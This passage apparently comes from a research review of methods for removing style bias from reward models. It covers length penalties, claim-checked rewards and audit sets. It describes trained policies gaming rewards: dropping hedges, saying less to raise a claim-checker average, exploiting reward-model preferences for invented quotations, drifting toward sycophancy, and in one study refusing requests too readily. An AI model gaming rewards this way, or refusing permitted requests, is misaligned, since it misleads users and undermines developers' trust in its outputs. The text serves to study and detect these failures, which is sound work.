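The researchers compared BiasReducer with two forms of retraining on five reward models. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, BiasReducer raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.7% for an earlier retraining method called RRM and 54.5% for retraining on rewritten answers. On Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer gained 18 points on average and RRM gained about 5. Both forms of retraining made InternLM2-7B slightly worse on that test.

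The gain on Arena-StyleConflict is hard to interpret, because a new bias towards short answers would also raise the score there. The RM-Bench result is better evidence, though it covers only pairs where style favours the worse answer.

Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train two small policies and to select from their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting answers as less padded and less sycophantic, with about the same quality as before. That is encouraging, but an LLM judge's quality rating doesn't measure how many claims are false.

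### Rewards from checked claims

Rewarding a model for true claims is a more direct way to make it truthful than removing the effect of style from the reward. F-DPO does this for whole answers by swapping the labels of preference pairs in which a false answer was preferred. Li and Ng's method uses a checker to score each sentence (+1 if supported, −1 if contradicted, 0 otherwise) and adds the average score to the reward for the final answer.

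Style can affect such a reward only through the checker's mistakes. But a policy can raise its average by saying less when the request is open-ended and has no final answer to check.

Suppose a policy could write ten sentences about Canberra, two with a 98% chance each of being true and eight with an 85% chance each, and the evidence contradicts every mistake. The expected score is 0.96 for each of the first two and 0.70 for each of the rest. The full answer averages 0.75, while an answer with only the two safest sentences averages 0.96. Training would favour the short answer, which leaves out about seven true sentences to avoid about one false one.

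Adding up the sentence scores instead of averaging them favors the full answer, which now gets 7.5 points, while the short one gets 1.9. But a sentence with only a 60% chance of being right also adds 0.2 points on average, so the policy gains by including ten such guesses, even though about four would be false. A larger penalty for mistakes can prevent this. If a contradicted sentence loses 3 points, adding a sentence raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues derive the same threshold for exam-style scoring.

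Even a well-chosen penalty does not make a policy useful. The policy could fill an answer with safe facts that nobody asked for, or replace a checkable claim that scores −1 with one that the evidence doesn't cover, which scores 0. Developers can add a reward for relevance and detail, but for open-ended questions they usually need a learned evaluator to score those qualities. That evaluator may have the same style preferences that checking claims was supposed to avoid.

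### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

A correction can also do harm by changing something it was not aimed at. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where developers remove one surface feature from the reward and optimisation pressure shifts to another. They demonstrated it with a penalty for long answers, one of the simplest corrections.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the more robust reward models in the tests of style described earlier. The training reward was

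reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where tokens are words or pieces of words. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value that differed only in their random seeds. Each run had 600 updates. For every prompt, the policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens, and the update favoured the ones with higher rewards.

With λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points. Zhou and colleagues report that, on the same reward model, the better answer in JudgeBiasBench's unedited pairs scored an average of 9.15 points higher than the worse one. The penalty was therefore large, although the two sets of prompts differ.

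The researchers then tested each policy on MMLU, where it picks one of several options, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where it writes a short factual answer. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference. The last row of the table shows how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

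| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, and neither length nor MMLU scores revealed a problem. But the policy with the strongest penalty gave far more wrong answers on TriviaQA and stated them with slightly more confidence. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so reward training in general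 was not responsible. Agreement with the user showed no clear trend.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8. Most of the increase came from a 0.15 drop in accuracy, since confidence rose by only 0.04.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the shift by noting that hedges take up tokens and that reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so a policy under pressure to be brief would drop its hedges. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but dropping a hedge does not make a right answer wrong. The experiment does not show why the policy produced fewer correct answers while still recognising them as often on MMLU. A run with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated feature would help show whether shorter answers were the problem or whether any penalty of that size would have disrupted training.

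The results for λ = 8 also varied considerably between runs. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, still below that of the unpenalised policy (0.53 to 0.58). The interval for λ = 4 overlaps that of the unpenalised policy, so the weaker penalty may not have reduced accuracy.

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and fairly short training, so it shows that a length penalty can reduce truthfulness but not how often this happens. A larger model that recalls the answers more reliably might lose less truthfulness. An earlier test suggests that the side effects also depend on the models. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. By GPT-4's ratings, the policies still got worse late in training, but this time they had become too quick to refuse requests, which is nearly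 the opposite of answering with too much confidence.

A corrected reward could still push a policy towards other features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched the reward model from the length experiment for biases, using edits that kept length the same. Of 17 suspected attributes, the model rewarded 10 that a strong LLM judge marked down, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. Both of these are hallucinations, so a policy that learned to exploit them would produce more false statements. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether their policy did.

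Answer length is also correlated with agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore also favour sycophancy, although it did not clearly do so in their experiment.

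### What a fixed audit set cannot show

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed audit set, before any policy has trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved. This is because the policy will write different answers from those in the set, and how its answers change depends on the model it started from.

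This example is based on their proof. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weight, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy matters to users. A developer then deletes the length term, which ends the push towards longer answers and any indirect push on features that correlate with length in the starting model's answers. At a certain level of optimisation pressure, the deletion shifts each feature by exactly its correlation with length, in the opposite direction. The table shows four starting models.

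| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | More accurate, with a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so any score on the audit set is the same too, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. Adding answers to the set or testing for more biases doesn't change this, because the starting models differ only in what they write.

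The third row resembles the length-penalty experiment. It also shows that a bias can change without any new reward for confidence. In that starting model, longer answers were less confident, so rewarding length had kept confidence down.

Even when the starting model stays the same, benchmarks such as RewardBench have a second limitation, which is that they check only which answer scores higher. A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it also halves the influence of the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. A correction that appears to make a policy more truthful may therefore simply have weakened the training.

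The theorem proves that audit scores can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models worked in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with how well they worked in training. An audit set is therefore useful for ruling out poor corrections, but a good score is not enough reason to trust a correction.

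A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the answers of policies trained with and without the correction. They must measure accuracy and every irrelevant feature that might shift, and it is hard to know which features those are.

### Re-tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections with five reward models in best-of-N selection. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across a whole dataset and subtracts it from the scores. The other, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, removes a length direction from the activations.

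On AlpacaEval's prompts, subtracting the curve cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, almost removing the bias by the usual measure. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On the maths problems of GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the same correction, and the four newer ones had a stronger length bias than before.

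Correcting a reward for length can create a bias that was not there before. Suppose difficult questions get long answers with high rewards and easy questions get short answers with low rewards, but reward does not depend on length among answers to the same question. Across the whole dataset, reward still rises with length. Subtracting that trend penalizes the longer answers to each question.

The effect on the selected answers was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and in one case accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points. The activation method did better, improving the outcome with four of the five reward models, but the researchers still say it can lower quality in some settings. This is a fair test of whether the methods carry over to answer selection, though the win rate again depends on an LLM judge.

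The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections for reward models and preference training. Five, including the two the researchers re-tested, lowered true quality, or the best available measure of it, in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained or selected answers, but the papers did not report enough about other features to rule out a new bias. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of those answers. None of the papers tested whether the resulting policy had become more confident.

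Few researchers measured both style bias and truthfulness, so the published results do not show whether removing a style bias usually makes a policy more truthful. Many of the surveyed corrections may still have worked, and a developer may reasonably accept a small shift in tone in exchange for more accurate answers.

### How to test a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers it leads to. Their advice, arranged as a procedure, is as follows:

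1. Choose at least two starting models from different families.
2. For each one, run best-of-N or a short training run with the original reward and again with the corrected reward.
3. Measure accuracy on both sets of answers with a method that is independent of the reward, such as an answer key.
4. Measure length, stated confidence and agreement with the user on the same answers, and preferably hedging and formatting too.
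5. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, to show whether it has changed the optimisation pressure.
6. If accuracy falls, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves accuracy, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.
7. If the correction was fitted to an audit set, fit it again to a different one, for example with labels from people instead of an LLM judge, and compare the results.

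In the length experiment, steps 3 and 4 would have exposed the problem after 600 updates. Best-of-N takes even less compute because it needs no training, but it can only select among answers the starting model already writes.

The procedure can detect a shift only in features that someone measures. The length experiment tracked confidence and agreement but not invented quotations, which the same reward model is known to favour. A developer who finds no change in the chosen features can conclude only that the bias did not move to those features.

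If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may stay the same while its errors become more persuasive. Comparing confidence on true and false answers separately would reveal this.

Short factual questions are also a limited test of truthfulness. A policy could keep its accuracy on TriviaQA and still add more false details to multi-paragraph answers, which have no answer key. Counting those errors requires people or a claim checker, and a checker can miss the same false claims as the reward model. A short training run may end before the harm appears, since heavier optimisation can increase false answers even when light optimisation reduces them.
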